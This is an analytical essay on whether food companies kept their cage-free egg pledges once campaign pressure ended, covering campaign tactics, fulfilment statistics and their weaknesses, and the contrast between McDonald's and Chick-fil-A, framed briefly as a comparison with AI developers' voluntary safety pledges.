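# Whether companies keep animal-welfare pledges after the campaign ends, and what that suggests about AI safety pledges

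## What the pledges promised and how campaigns won them

A cage-free pledge is a company's public promise to buy or sell only eggs from hens that live outside cages, usually by a stated year. Animal-welfare groups won a few pledges from American food companies in the 2000s and most of the large ones in 2015 and 2016, then took the campaign abroad. More than 2,700 companies worldwide have made cage-free pledges, according to *Crunch time for cage-free*, a newsletter from Open Philanthropy, which funded much of the campaigning. The most common deadline was 2025. Faunalytics, in *Tactics In Practice*, counts over 1,000 pledges due that year, about 40% of the total.

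AI developers have made voluntary public promises to test their models for dangerous abilities, keep them secure and hold back if the tests go badly. Those promises are still few and recent, whereas the egg promises are older and more numerous, and a large share of them have come due. The egg promises therefore allow a fairly direct look at whether companies that promise under public pressure to do something expensive later actually do it once the pressure has eased. If some do and others don't, the next questions are what made the difference and whether AI developers are in the same position.

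### Cages, enriched cages and barns

A battery cage is a small wire cage for laying hens. *Initial Grants to Support Corporate Cage-free Reforms* (Bollard, 2016) describes the typical American version as about the size of a microwave oven and shared by four to eleven hens. A hen in such a cage can stand, eat, drink and lay, but she cannot spread her wings, perch, nest or bathe in dust. Much of the inside account of the campaigns comes from Lewis Bollard, who was funding them as head of farm-animal grants at Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving).

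An enriched cage, also called a furnished or colony cage, is a larger cage with a perch, a nest area and usually some litter to scratch in. Cage-free housing lets the hens move about a barn, which may be an aviary with several tiers, have raised slatted floors beside an area of litter, or have a single level of litter. Cage-free hens do not necessarily go outdoors.

The table gives minimum space per hen. The American figures for battery cages come from the standard of the egg industry's trade association, United Egg Producers' *2025 Cage Housing UEP Animal Welfare Guidelines for U.S. Egg Laying Flocks* (2024), and those for barns come from its *2024 Cage-Free Housing Animal Welfare Guidelines for U.S. Egg Laying Flocks* (2023). Compassion in World Farming's *Laying hen standards matrix summary* lists the American figure for enriched cages, which is a certification standard. The European figures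 are legal minimums from the European Union's *Council Directive 1999/74/EC* (1999).

| Housing | United States | European Union | What the hen has |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery cage | 67 sq in (white hens) or 76 sq in (brown hens) | 550 cm² (85 sq in), illegal since 2012 | Feed, water, a sloping floor |
| Enriched cage | 116 sq in | 750 cm² (116 sq in) | The same, plus nest, perch and litter |
| Cage-free barn | 144 sq in with tiers or slats, 216 sq in on one level | 1,111 cm² (172 sq in) | Nests, perches, litter, room to walk and flap |

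A white hen at the cage minimum has a little over two-thirds the area of a sheet of American letter paper, which measures 93.5 square inches. In a tiered barn she has about a sheet and a half of floor and six inches of perch, and she can use the whole barn. Her guaranteed share of litter is 21.6 square inches, roughly the size of a postcard. These standards are modest, and they are not universal. Pelos (2022), in *What is the effect of cage-free corporate outreach on egg-laying hens' welfare?*, notes that "cage-free" has no single legal definition.

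Bollard and the egg industry disagreed about whether cage-free housing was better for hens. Bollard relied on a Dutch review that scored housing systems from 0 to 10 for welfare. Battery cages scored 0, enriched cages 2.3 and every cage-free system at least 5.8. The Washington Post's *How eggs became a victory for the animal welfare movement* reported a 2015 study, backed by the food industry, that found more deaths and worse air in cage-free aviaries than in colony cages. It also quoted the president of United Egg Producers denying that cage-free housing was better for hens. Bollard replied that the study had biased the comparison against cage-free housing, because its cage-free hens had grown up partly in cages, belonged to a breed that cage-free farms seldom use, and lived under a manager who had only ever run cages. That is a fair objection to the finding on deaths, though it doesn't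 show that cage-free barns are safe. Open Philanthropy later reviewed the research, kept its preference for cage-free housing, and admitted that it should have done the review sooner.

The enriched cage was the compromise on offer. In 2011 the Humane Society of the United States and United Egg Producers agreed to ask Congress for a national law requiring enriched cages, but the plan failed in 2014 when Congress would not pass it. As late as March 2015, a coalition backed by McDonald's and General Mills published a report that, in Bollard's reading, largely endorsed enriched cages. The pledges that followed ruled them out, so a supplier that had spent money on bigger cages could not use them to fill a cage-free order.

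### Which eggs a pledge covers

Food companies buy eggs in three forms. Shell eggs are whole eggs, sold in cartons or cracked in a restaurant kitchen. Liquid eggs, which the trade also calls egg products, come from plants that break the shells and sell the contents in bulk. Ingredient eggs are already part of another food, such as mayonnaise, cake or a sauce, when the company buys or sells it. USDA's *Egg Products* (2026) reports that American plants broke 2.41 billion dozen shell eggs in 2025, or about 29 billion eggs.

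A "100% cage-free" pledge should cover eggs in all three forms, and Compassion in World Farming (2017) read it that way in the first edition of EggTrack, its yearly tally of what companies report. But several retailers had promised less. Target's and Aldi's pledges covered only shell eggs, and Albertsons' covered shell eggs and the liquid eggs it sold at retail. BJ's Wholesale Club set deadlines of 2022 for shell eggs and 2025 for liquid eggs. Compassion in World Farming could not tell which eggs some other retailers' published figures described, so it assumed shell eggs.

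The same problem affects progress reports. Dunkin' Donuts reported that it was 10% cage-free, but counted only the eggs in its breakfast sandwiches. Publix reported that half of its shell egg "offerings" were cage-free, which could mean half the cartons sold or half the varieties on the shelf. Five years later, in *Sixth EggTrack highlights global cage free progress* (2022), Compassion in World Farming still found British restaurant companies that had promised to convert every kind of egg but reported only on shell eggs. Shoppers can check the label on a carton but not the egg in a muffin, so companies can most easily fall short unnoticed on eggs used as ingredients.

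### How a campaign ran

Five organisations did most of the work of winning and tracking these pledges. The Humane League, an American group, specialises in pressing companies one at a time. It convenes the Open Wing Alliance, an international coalition whose members make the same demands in other countries. Compassion in World Farming, a British charity with an American branch, has mainly tracked what companies report. Humane World for Animals, formerly the Humane Society of the United States, negotiated many of the early pledges and also campaigned for state laws against cages. Mercy for Animals supplied undercover footage from farms and later ran its own campaigns.

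*Why Are US Corporate Cage-Free Campaigns Succeeding?* (Bollard, 2017) gives the fullest account of the campaigners' method. Advocates began in private, spending years getting to know decision-makers at large food companies and holding annual sessions to help egg buyers write and carry out policies. When a company hesitated, advocates asked for a meeting and showed it the campaign they were about to launch. Many companies gave in at that point. *How the Open Wing Alliance has Helped Free Hundreds of Millions* (Open Philanthropy, 2024) opens with one such meeting, in September 2016, at the headquarters of the French retailer Carrefour.

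If the company still refused or wouldn't meet, the groups went public and concentrated on that one brand. Supporters signed petitions, filled its Facebook page with complaints and protested outside its stores. The groups bought advertising around its head office, filed shareholder resolutions and, for the most stubborn targets, recruited film stars to write letters. Bollard thought videos of caged hens worked especially well because they clashed with the pictures of farming the companies had been showing their customers.

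When a company conceded, it often announced the pledge in a joint press release negotiated with the advocates. Advocates then took out advertisements in the grocery and restaurant trade press to praise the company, partly so that its competitors would see them, and approached those competitors next. They worked through the industry by sector, starting with the caterers that run canteens and moving on to fast food, manufacturers and finally grocers, so that each company heard about rivals of its own kind. Josh Balk, who was negotiating for the Humane Society, told Fortune (2016) that no argument was more powerful than telling a company that its competitors were doing something it was not.

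Campaigns could win pledges quickly. Mercy for Animals launched a campaign against the grocer Safeway in January 2016 and secured a pledge from the company by the start of March. Kroger, a larger rival, announced its own goal on 2 March.

The campaigns were not the only possible cause of the pledges. Companies tended to credit their customers, and McDonald's (2015) presented its decision as a response to changing expectations and preferences. California's new rules on egg sales had also just taken effect, in January 2015. Bollard's case for the campaigns rests partly on timing. Costco's chief executive refused a cage-free policy, but the company adopted one months later, as the campaign against it grew. Bollard also notes that after Burger King pledged in April 2012, advocates turned to the crates that confine breeding pigs, and no other major food company followed for two years. The pledges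 resumed once the campaigns did. This lull is weak evidence on its own, because it is a single episode and overlapped with the truce between the Humane Society and the egg producers. Faunalytics, a research group that serves advocates, concludes that the case studies show a relationship but fall short of proving cause. For companies like Costco and Safeway, though, which agreed to pledge in the middle of a campaign, pressure is by far the most likely explanation. Their later conduct is interesting because a company that pledged in order to end a campaign has no obvious reason to keep spending money after the campaign has ended.

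### The burst of 2015 and 2016, and the choice of 2025

The early pledges set early deadlines or none at all. Shortly before many more companies made pledges, Common Dreams (2015) listed deadlines of 2017 for Burger King, 2020 for Unilever, and 2019 or 2020 for the caterers Aramark, Sodexo and Compass. General Mills had set no timeline.

On 9 September 2015 McDonald's announced that its nearly 16,000 restaurants in the United States and Canada would use only cage-free eggs within ten years. The trade publication WATTAgNet, in *Cage-free pledges*, called it a tipping point. Dozens of companies followed, including Taco Bell and Wendy's in the next few months, Costco in December without a deadline, and Target in January 2016 with a deadline of 2025. Open Philanthropy's first grants arrived around then. Until that point, by Bollard's count, the groups campaigning against battery cages had together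 spent less than $1 million a year on the issue and had fewer than seven people working on it full time. The grants, about $3 million split among four groups, let them run several large campaigns at once, and during 2016 they won pledges from Safeway, Kroger, Albertsons, Walmart and the rest of the 25 largest American grocers. By April 2017 over 200 American companies had pledged. The Department of Agriculture estimated that their pledges would affect about 225 million hens, roughly 70% of the country's non-organic flock. Bollard conceded that once the first big companies had pledged, much or all of this might have happened without his foundation's money.

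McDonald's ten-year deadline fell in 2025, and that year became the usual deadline for other companies. In Compassion in World Farming's list of companies that had disclosed no progress by July 2017, eight of the twelve fast-food chains had a 2025 deadline. So did all ten retailers, either as their only deadline or as the later of two. Hotels and cruise lines, many of which had pledged separately, had deadlines ranging from 2015 to 2025.

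Companies as different as burger chains and supermarkets probably arrived at the same deadline by copying. They did say they needed a long time to change their supply, and the hens did not yet exist, but that explains why the date was distant better than why it was shared. Faunalytics notes that many deadlines came from campaign pressure or an adopted benchmark date, without a realistic timeline behind them. When Burger King failed to meet its 2017 deadline, it moved to 2025, which Animal Wellness Action's *Are we heading for a crash* identifies as the date McDonald's, Walmart and many others had already chosen. A shared date made a pledge easy to ask for and easy to give, but it also meant that a great many buyers would need cage-free eggs at the same time.

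### Why a promise is cheap on the day

When a company makes a cage-free pledge, it initially has to do no more than publish a statement, and it keeps buying the same eggs. In return, the protests stop, the organisers publicly praise the company, and it no longer lags its rivals. The costs come later, and much of the cost falls first on farmers, because they own the barns.

*Will Companies Make Good on Cage-Free Pledges?* (Bollard, 2019) estimates that the switch to cage-free eggs would cost the American egg industry between $7 billion and $9.5 billion. Cage-free eggs also cost more to produce once the barns are built, about 36% more by Bollard's estimate, though Faunalytics cites producers' estimates that start at 8% to 19%. On either estimate, a buyer that switches early pays more for eggs than its slower competitors.

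Pledges also put farmers in an awkward position, because a pledge doesn't commit a company to order eggs. A farmer who converts his barns in 2018 carries seven years of extra cost, with no certainty of a higher price, if his customers keep buying caged eggs until the last month of 2025. If he waits, he won't have cage-free eggs when his customers want them, and they can blame the shortage. *What do Egg Producers Think of US Food Industry Demands for Cage-Free?* (Hein, 2016) already reported doubt that producers could meet the buyers' timelines. By 2019 some producers had halted their conversion plans, citing weak demand, and others were installing "combi" systems that could switch between caged and cage-free. Bollard proposed that companies set milestones on the way to 2025 so that farmers would see orders before the deadline, but few had done so.

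From mid-2016, the American campaign groups and their partners were raising money for cage-free campaigns in Latin America, Europe and India, and they had begun asking companies for a second set of pledges, on chickens raised for meat. Compassion in World Farming (2016) was arguing, when pledges were coming fastest, that companies should report progress on their cage-free pledges even when it was slow. But fewer than 50 full-time advocates had won pledges from over 300 American companies, and monitoring 300 companies for a decade is different work from campaigning against them one at a time. When the first EggTrack report appeared in September 2017, only 27% of the 73 companies it followed had disclosed any progress.

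By 2019 Marriott and Burger King had already postponed pledges due in 2015 and 2017, and Disney and Hilton had only partly met theirs. In a survey that year, the largest American egg producers said they expected most hens to still be in cages in 2025. Karolina Sarek, a researcher at Charity Entrepreneurship, looked at food companies' record on earlier social-responsibility promises and predicted that just under half of the companies making new animal-welfare pledges would keep them. Some of her evidence was thin, including a finding that four large companies had kept about half of their promises since 2000. Bollard was more hopeful. In his favor, the cage-free share of the American flock had risen from 6% in 2014 to 20%, and most of the pledges had six years left to run.

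## How many cage-free pledges were kept by their deadlines

By February 2026, two months after the most common deadline, companies had fulfilled 64% of the cage-free pledges that had come due, according to figures Faunalytics took from the campaigners' database. The rate had been 92% in July 2025. It dropped because of the pledges due in 2025. There were more than a thousand of them, and a rough calculation from the published counts suggests companies had kept only about a third.

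Nearly all of these counts come from campaign groups, which raise money on their victories and have little reason to understate them. Their reports of missed pledges are therefore probably accurate, but the successes they report need closer checking, starting with what the groups count as success.

### What counts as a fulfilled pledge

The Open Wing Alliance uses ChickenWatch, a public database that lists each pledge's deadline, the company's continent and industry, and whether advocates won the pledge by campaign or by dialogue. Each entry links to the policy and to any progress report, which is the company's published figure for how much of its supply meets the pledge so far. Since 2021 the Alliance has published a yearly report on the pledges whose deadlines have passed. Its *Cage-Free Egg Fulfillment Report* (2022) sorts those pledges into three groups. "Fulfilled" means the company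 has met the pledge completely, "Reporting" means it has met part of the pledge and publishes its progress, and "Not Reporting" means it has published nothing about where it stands. The fulfilment rate is the share of pledges past their deadlines that are "Fulfilled".

A company joins that group by publicly announcing that all its eggs now come from cage-free farms. According to Faunalytics, advocates confirm the claim by reading the company's website or reports, asking a supplier, or relying on an outside audit. Any one of these can be enough, so many entries presumably rest on the company's own word. A company that switched but never announced it would be missed and counted as "Not Reporting", though this error seems rarer because companies that have spent money on switching have good reason to tell people.

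A cage-free pledge counts as fulfilled only when all the eggs a company buys are cage-free. Viking Cruises was buying 99% cage-free eggs a year after it published its pledge, but it did not fulfill the pledge until it reached 100% in early 2025. Global pledges are harder for multinationals to fulfill, because their whole global supply chain must be cage-free (Open Wing Alliance, 2024).

The Alliance has relaxed the test by accepting cage-free credits, which are certificates that a buyer pays for to fund cage-free production elsewhere. In February 2026 the Open Wing Alliance (2026) congratulated Lagardère Travel Retail, which runs shops and restaurants in airports and stations, on fulfilling its pledge worldwide. In Asia, 62% of the company's eggs were physically cage-free, and credits covered the other 38%. Lagardère published this split and was the first company to report using credits to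 reach full fulfilment, so credits can hardly have affected the earlier rates, though they could affect later ones.

### The record up to 2024

The Alliance's rates rose slowly for five years.

| Pledges due by the end of | Counted in | Number due | Fulfilled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | April 2021 | not given | 85% |
| 2021 | April 2022 | 982 | 88% |
| 2022 | Spring 2023 | about 1,300 | 89% |
| 2023 | April 2024 | 1,342 | 89% |
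| 2024 | July 2025 | 1,147 | 92% |

The count of 982 appeared in Ethical Marketing News. The figure of about 1,300 is inferred from the Open Wing Alliance (2023), which reported that 1,157 companies had fulfilled their pledges, a rate of 89%. The last two counts come from the Open Wing Alliance (2024) and Ethical Marketing News' *New Report* (2025), which carried the Alliance's announcement of the 92% figure.

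These rates measure eventual fulfilment, so a company that promised to finish by 2018 and finished in 2023 counts the same as one that finished on time. Sarfas (2025), in *Global Cage-Free Egg Fulfillment Rate Jumps to 92%*, wrote for The Humane League that the vast majority of companies with 2024 deadlines had kept their pledges on time, but the published rate can't confirm that. When Betts (2025), the Alliance's director, announced the 92% online, a reader raised the same problem and suggested counting only what companies had completed by the end of the deadline year. The reader also noticed that the latest count ran to July and the previous one only to April, which gave companies three extra months. Betts replied that a large investigation of egg farms had delayed the report, and that an April count would also have exceeded the previous year's rate.

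Each report also includes pledges from all earlier deadlines, so the pledges due in a single new year can barely change the overall rate. If the inferred 1,300 is right, only about 40 pledges fell due in 2023. If companies had broken all of them, the rate would still have been 86%. The steady rates of 88%, 89% and 89% mostly reflected pledges kept in earlier years, so they were weak evidence that companies were still keeping their pledges as new deadlines arrived.

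The reported number of pledges due fell from 1,342 in the 2024 report to 1,147 in the 2025 report. It should have risen, because every pledge due by 2023 was also due by 2024. The two reports may have counted different things. The Alliance uses "companies" and "commitments" almost interchangeably, and in 2024 it reported 1,199 fulfilled "companies" where The Humane League's *At 89%, the cage-free policy fulfillment rate is still holding strong* (2024) gave 1,201 fulfilled "commitments". A company can make separate pledges for separate regions, so both totals could be right if the 1,342 were pledges and the 1,147 are companies.

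The Alliance may instead have cleaned its database, removing companies that had closed or merged, or pledges without a public deadline. Nothing it published with these figures shows whether it did. The 2024 figures leave 143 pledges unmet, while the newer ones leave about 92 (8% of 1,147). Companies may have fulfilled some of the other 51 or so late, and the Alliance may have deleted the rest. Because the total number of pledges fell by 15%, the rise from 89% to 92% is too small to support a conclusion.

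The regional rates in the 2025 report differ by much more than that. Companies had fulfilled 96% of the pledges due by 2024 in Europe, 94% in Oceania, 90% in Latin America, 88% in Africa, 86% in Asia and 77% in North America, where the big corporate campaigns began. Faunalytics notes that companies have fulfilled a far smaller number of pledges in Africa and Asia, so a handful of companies could change the surprisingly high percentages there.

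Rates also varied by sector. In the 2024 report, distributors scored 100%, egg producers 98%, manufacturers 96%, retailers 93%, restaurants 89%, caterers 87% and hotels and other hospitality companies 81%. The Humane League's figures cover companies that had either fulfilled their pledges or were "reporting significant progress". Including the second group probably raises the overall rate only slightly, because just 2% of all due pledges were in the "Reporting" group that year. Two years earlier, Food Processing gave a rate for manufacturers of 92%, or 231 of 250, counting only fulfilled pledges. The magazine thought that American state laws had helped.

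The sector counts are less trustworthy. In 2023 the Alliance listed 509 restaurant companies and 269 manufacturers that had fulfilled their pledges. In 2024 it listed 394 and 231, and the counts for every other sector had also fallen, even though the total had grown. The 231 manufacturers match the 2022 figure, so somebody probably pasted an old list into the 2024 press release. The sector counts also don't add up to the number of pledges, because the Alliance counts some pledges under more than one industry.

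Most companies that missed their deadlines did not publicly report their progress. In the 2023 report, 4% of due pledges were unmet but had public progress figures, and 7% had no public figures. A year later, the shares were 2% and 7%.

### The pledges due in 2025

In 2022 the Alliance wrote that it expected companies to fulfil every pledge due by 2025 on time. In 2025 it still described the record as a good sign for the coming deadline. It also said that more pledges would fall due at the end of 2025 than in all previous years combined. Its own counts don't quite support that claim, but the 2025 cohort was big enough to lower the cumulative fulfilment rate, which had barely changed since 2022.

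Faunalytics reports that companies kept 64% of all pledges due by the end of 2025 and 93% of those with a 2024 deadline. The rate for pledges due in 2025 alone can be estimated. The Alliance counts more than 2,750 pledges in all, and about 40% of them, or roughly 1,100, were due in 2025. Its reports differ on the number of older pledges, with one giving 1,147 and another 1,342.

| | With 1,147 older pledges | With 1,342 older pledges |
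|---|---|---|
| Older pledges kept, at 93% | 1,067 | 1,248 |
| All pledges due, adding 1,100 for 2025 | 2,247 | 2,442 |
| All pledges kept, at 64% | 1,438 | 1,563 |
| Kept pledges that were due in 2025 | 371 | 315 |
| Share of the 1,100 | 34% | 29% |

The more recent count of 1,147 is the better guess, because the February 2026 figures come from the same database after the unexplained change that led to this count. It puts the share of pledges kept on time at about a third. If only 1,000 pledges fell due in 2025, the two estimates drop to 31% and 25%.

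The calculation assumes that the 93% covers every pledge due in 2024 or earlier, which is consistent with the Alliance's figure of 92% from seven months before. It also treats companies and commitments as the same thing, because the sources do. An error in either assumption could not plausibly raise the result from a third to more than half.

A more serious worry is that February is early to be counting. The Alliance usually waits until April, and a company that finished in December might not announce it until its next annual report. The rate for 2025 will surely rise somewhat as those announcements come in, but about 640 more companies would have to announce that they had finished for it to match the 92% rate for earlier pledges.

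Some American manufacturers seem to have abandoned their pledges, not just fallen behind on reporting. The Humane League's *As Cage-Free Egg Supply Peaks, New Report Highlights Manufacturers Risking Brand Trust* (August 2026) lists Campbell's among the successes, with 100% reached in 2025. Land O'Lakes and Flowers Foods had missed the 2025 deadline, published no progress and removed their pledges. Companies that are only a few months late in reporting don't usually remove their pledges.

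Companies don't seem to have rushed to finish just before the deadline, either. In late spring 2025, Open Philanthropy counted over 1,400 companies that had already fulfilled their pledges, whatever the deadline. The calculation above gives about 1,440 pledges kept by the following February, counting only those already due. The two figures aren't exactly comparable, because some of the 1,400 companies had later deadlines. Still, most companies that kept a 2025 pledge had probably done so more than six months early, and few of those still short by then caught up in the final months.

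Pledges with earlier deadlines did much better partly because companies have had longer to fulfil them. Selection probably matters as well, since a company that chose 2018 or 2020 is likely to have known how it would meet that deadline, whereas many companies chose 2025 because others had. The early successes were also concentrated in Europe, where the law had already banned battery cages and where the 2018 peak in fulfilments was most pronounced. The high early rate therefore came from a different mix of companies from those with later deadlines.

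### Averages among the companies that report

EggTrack, Compassion in World Farming's yearly tally, measures partial progress, which a fulfilment rate leaves out. It averages the percentage of eggs that each company reports as cage-free. The 2025 edition covered 852 pledges by 602 businesses, according to Footprint's *Egg challenge not quite cracked*. The average was 85% worldwide, 94% in Europe and 97% in Britain.

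Those averages look far better than a third. They cover different companies and include pledges with other deadlines, but the main problem is that they leave out companies that don't publish figures. In 2019, Compassion in World Farming reported that companies had disclosed progress on 26% of the pledges due in 2025, and that the pledges with disclosed progress were on average 52% fulfilled. The average across all the 2025 pledges would have been about 14% if the companies that didn't report had made no progress, and 52% if they had done as well as the others. The true average was somewhere between, probably nearer 14%, because companies with good numbers are more willing to publish them. This kind of average can even rise when a company does badly and stops reporting.

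The British figures show a second difference, because the 71 reported pledges averaged 97% cage-free, but only 31 of the 49 British companies that EggTrack followed (63%) had finished in every category of egg. If each of the other 18 companies had one unfinished pledge and reported on it, those pledges would have averaged about 88% cage-free. The Alliance would count them as broken, even though most of the hens they covered would have been out of cages.

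In mid-2025, 87.3% of the shell eggs sold by British retailers were cage-free, up from 78.5% six months earlier, according to figures from the market research firm Kantar reported in BakeryAndSnacks' *UK companies must crack on with cage-free egg pledges* (2025). Such a fast rise suggests that retailers were hurrying to meet a deadline, which makes Britain an exception to the worldwide pattern. Kantar's figure includes shops that never made a pledge, but it leaves out restaurants and food factories.

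### Counting hens

Probably the most important objection to the fulfilment rate came in another comment on Betts's announcement. If large egg buyers keep their pledges less often than small ones, then 92% of pledges could mean much less than 92% of the promised change. The reader suggested weighting each pledge by the number of hens it covers. Betts's reply dealt with the timing of the count, and the Alliance still counts a hotel chain and a national grocer as one pledge each in its headline rate.

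The share of pledges kept can differ widely from the share of hens out of cages. In a hypothetical case, nine restaurant chains each buy the eggs of 1,000 hens, and one supermarket buys the eggs of a million. The restaurants go fully cage-free and the supermarket stops at 30%. Nine of the ten pledges are kept, a fulfilment rate of 90%. Average progress among companies that publish figures is 93%, and it would rise to 100% if the supermarket stopped publishing. But only about 31% of the hens are out of cages.

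The real figures vary in much the same way. The table compares the Alliance's 2025 rates and EggTrack's averages with the share of all hens that live outside cages. The hen shares come from Open Philanthropy's figures for mid-2025 and, for the world, from Faunalytics.

| | Pledges due by 2024 that companies had fulfilled | Average among companies reporting to EggTrack | Share of all hens that are cage-free |
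|---|---|---|---|
| World | 92% | 85% | 16% |
| Europe | 96% | 94% | 62% |
| Britain | not given | 97% | 82% |
| North America | 77% | not given | 45% (United States) |

The last column doesn't measure how many pledges were kept, and in most of the world it would be unfair to use it that way, because most hens lay for buyers who never made a pledge. The worldwide figures are also rough. The Alliance wrote in 2022 that more than 6 billion hens were in tiny cages, and in 2024 that about 4 billion were in battery cages. Two billion hens didn't leave cages in two years, so the estimate or the definition must have changed.

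The comparison is fairer in the United States because the pledges covered so much of the market. Faunalytics cites an estimate that 75% of American hens would have to be cage-free by 2025 for companies to meet their pledges, but only about 45% were in the middle of that year. Open Philanthropy puts the share a decade earlier at about 13%, while Faunalytics puts it at 6% in 2015, perhaps because only one figure includes organic hens. From either starting point, the share had risen a little over half of the way to 75%. State laws against caged eggs caused some of that increase, so the pledges alone achieved less.

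The cage-free share of the American flock barely rose around the deadline. It had climbed from 20% in 2019 to 45.7% in the figure the Alliance published in August 2025, or about four percentage points a year. By late March 2026, after the largest set of deadlines in the campaign's history had passed, it was 46.4%, according to USDA's *Egg Markets Overview* (2026). Bird flu complicates the comparison somewhat. Supplies of caged eggs had fallen more than those of cage-free eggs during the outbreak, which would have raised the cage-free share in 2025 and held it back as caged flocks recovered. Even so, if the big American buyers had honoured their pledges that winter, the share would have had to rise by tens of points.

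The pledges still appear to have helped hens. Open Philanthropy estimates that 150 million fewer hens were in cages in the United States, Europe and Britain in 2025 than ten years before, even though people in all three places were eating more eggs. That is the number at any one time. Farmers replace their hens every year or two, so by the same estimate well over 300 million individual birds have avoided a cage. Laws account for part of the decline. But Faunalytics describes a study of 44 countries over 13 years in which each new pledge was associated with a rise of 0.035 percentage points in the share of hens in cage-free housing, or 3.5 points per hundred pledges, after accounting for legislation. The study is observational, and countries where companies are willing to make pledges may differ in other ways, but it is still the best evidence that the pledges had an effect of their own.

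An average effect per pledge also hides large differences in how many hens each pledge affects. One study estimated that 16 Canadian pledges would improve conditions for about 147,000 hens if kept, or roughly 9,000 hens per pledge. Open Philanthropy looked at seven companies that had fallen behind, dropped their pledges or stopped reporting: Walmart, Kroger, Target, Albertsons, Subway, Best Western and Marriott. It found that each appeared to be at least 25% cage-free. Their partial progress already covered more than 30 million hens, an average of over 4 million per company, though state laws may have forced much of it. The Alliance counts these as seven unmet pledges among hundreds, but what these companies do next matters more for American hens than whether several hundred smaller ones finish on time.

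## McDonald's, Chick-fil-A and the bird flu explanation

McDonald's made its cage-free pledge in September 2015 and Chick-fil-A in March 2016, each with a deadline about ten years away. Both bought eggs in the same national market during the same bird flu epidemic. McDonald's finished converting its American restaurants at the end of 2023. Chick-fil-A has until the end of 2026, but it now calls the outcome uncertain and cites bird flu as a reason. Other late companies have given the same explanation, and comparing the two chains is a reasonable way to test it.

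### How McDonald's converted two billion eggs

McDonald's had been buying a little over 13 million cage-free eggs a year, less than 1% of the roughly 2 billion eggs its American restaurants used, according to Fortune's *Coming to a McDonald's near you* (2015). The New York Times' *McDonald's Plans a Shift to Eggs From Only Cage-Free Hens* reported that the switch could take as long as ten years because fewer than 10% of American hens lived outside cages.

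In April 2019 McDonald's (2019) announced that 33% of its American egg supply was cage-free and that it would buy 726 million cage-free eggs that year. It was then three and a half years into a ten-year pledge, so it was almost exactly on a steady pace. In February 2024 McDonald's (2024) announced that it had reached 100%, two years early, after buying almost 2 billion eggs in 2023. These are the company's own figures. The Humane Society of the United States accepted them, but it had worked with McDonald's on its welfare policies and had an interest in the pledge's success. If the figures are right, McDonald's made about two-thirds of the switch between 2019 and 2023, and bird flu was killing hens for the last two of those years.

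McDonald's gets all its American eggs from Cargill, an agricultural company with a business group devoted to serving the chain. The Minnesota Star Tribune's *McDonald's eggs are now 100% cage-free with assist from Cargill* (2024) reports that Cargill provided about $850 million in financing and offered long-term contracts to egg producers that switched to cage-free. McDonald's paid more for each cage-free egg but did not invest directly in barns, according to Bloomberg's *McDonald's Quest for Specialty Eggs Cuts Cage-Free Prices for All* (2019). McDonald's also brought its egg farmers together once a year to compare what had worked.

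Forsman Farms, a family business in Minnesota, had no cage-free barns when McDonald's made its pledge, and the family doubted it could convert. By 2019 the business had built five, and a third of its eggs were cage-free. Unlike a pledge, a long-term contract commits the buyer to take the eggs, and a farmer can show it to a bank when seeking a loan.

McDonald's could support contracts like these because it knows fairly well how many eggs it will need. At about 300 eggs per hen per year, 2 billion eggs take fewer than 7 million hens, or about 2% of the American flock. That is enough to occupy whole farms for years, but small enough to supply before the rest of the industry converts. Its customers also don't choose between two kinds of egg on a shelf. In February 2019 cage-free eggs cost 81 cents more per dozen than conventional ones, which is less than 7 cents on a sandwich with one egg. For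 2 billion eggs that premium would be about $135 million a year, although McDonald's has not disclosed what it actually pays. The gap in production costs has since become much smaller, and Open Philanthropy put it at 19 cents a dozen, or 1.6 cents an egg, in mid-2025.

McDonald's original pledge also covered Canada, but the achievement it announced in 2024 concerned only the United States. In Canada, 30% of its eggs were cage-free in 2019. McDonald's had also made no worldwide pledge when The Accountability Board, an investor group, filed its *Advisory vote on worldwide switch to cage-free eggs at McDonald's Corporation*.

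### Chick-fil-A's uncertain goal

Chick-fil-A's pledge was just as clear. The company promised to serve only cage-free eggs in all its restaurants nationwide by the end of 2026, according to Refrigerated & Frozen Foods' *Chick-fil-A to source 100% cage-free eggs over next 10 years*. It said it had already begun working with its egg suppliers.

On its website, Chick-fil-A now describes its ability to meet the goal on time as "uncertain due to numerous industry dynamics" and the impact of bird flu. It says it will keep serving cage-free eggs where state law requires them, which commits it only to obeying the law. It doesn't give the percentage of its eggs that are cage-free, so nobody outside the company can tell how close it is to the goal. When Fox News asked about the pledge in April 2026, the company declined to comment beyond the statement on its website. It didn't answer when Savor Nation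 asked where in the supply chain the difficulties had arisen. The Humane League lists it among the companies that have given no evidence of real action.

Tasting Table's headline, *Chick-Fil-A Is Breaking Its Promise To Only Use Cage-Free Eggs By 2026*, goes slightly too far, since the deadline hasn't passed and the company hasn't withdrawn the pledge. But Chick-fil-A's explanation is old. It refers to the effect of bird flu "over the past several months", yet Open Philanthropy was already quoting the phrase about industry dynamics in June 2025, and Fox News found the same wording ten months later, after the egg market had changed completely. Chick-fil-A also set a goal in 2014 of selling only antibiotic-free chicken within five years, but Good Morning America reported that it later backtracked amid concern about supply.

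A company risks little by staying silent if its customers don't know about its pledge. In a survey of American egg consumers, Caputo (2023) found that 56% did not know whether their grocery store had made a cage-free pledge. Diners probably know even less about a restaurant's eggs.

US Foods, a distributor that supplies restaurants and canteens, has blamed "market forces outside our control", especially bird flu. A distributor has less control than McDonald's because its customers decide which eggs to order. But this was already true when US Foods made its pledge, and customers' reluctance to order cage-free eggs is a different problem from a shortage of them.

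### The outbreak and the price of eggs

Bird flu was a known risk when both chains made their pledges. An outbreak in 2014 and 2015 had led to the deaths of more than 50 million American birds, mostly laying hens and turkeys, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Highly Pathogenic Avian Influenza (HPAI) Outbreak in Poultry, 2022-Present* (2025). The outbreak's last case was in June 2015. McDonald's announced its pledge three months later, while egg farms were still restocking, and Chick-fil-A followed six months after that.

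The current bird flu outbreak reached commercial poultry in February 2022. When the virus is found in a single bird, the farmer has to kill the whole flock (University of Tennessee Institute of Agriculture, 2025). Arkansas Farm Bureau's *Egg prices have flown the coop* (2025) reports that it takes at least 141 days from setting an egg in an incubator to a new hen's first egg, and 70 more until she lays at her peak. With time added for cleaning the barn, a farm that loses its hens is out of normal production for seven months or more.

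Most of the birds lost have been laying hens. Farms lost 38 million of them in 2024 and another 18.8 million in January 2025, the worst month of the outbreak up to then, according to USDA figures in Daily Leader's *Egg layers down, replacement birds coming*. The Poultry Site's *US egg prices fall sharply as flock rebuilds after HPAI losses* (2026) reports a total of 151.2 million by spring 2026. Farmers restocked as they went, so the flock never shrank by nearly that much. It averaged 310 million hens in 2020 and 2021 and 296 million over the next three years, a drop of 5%.

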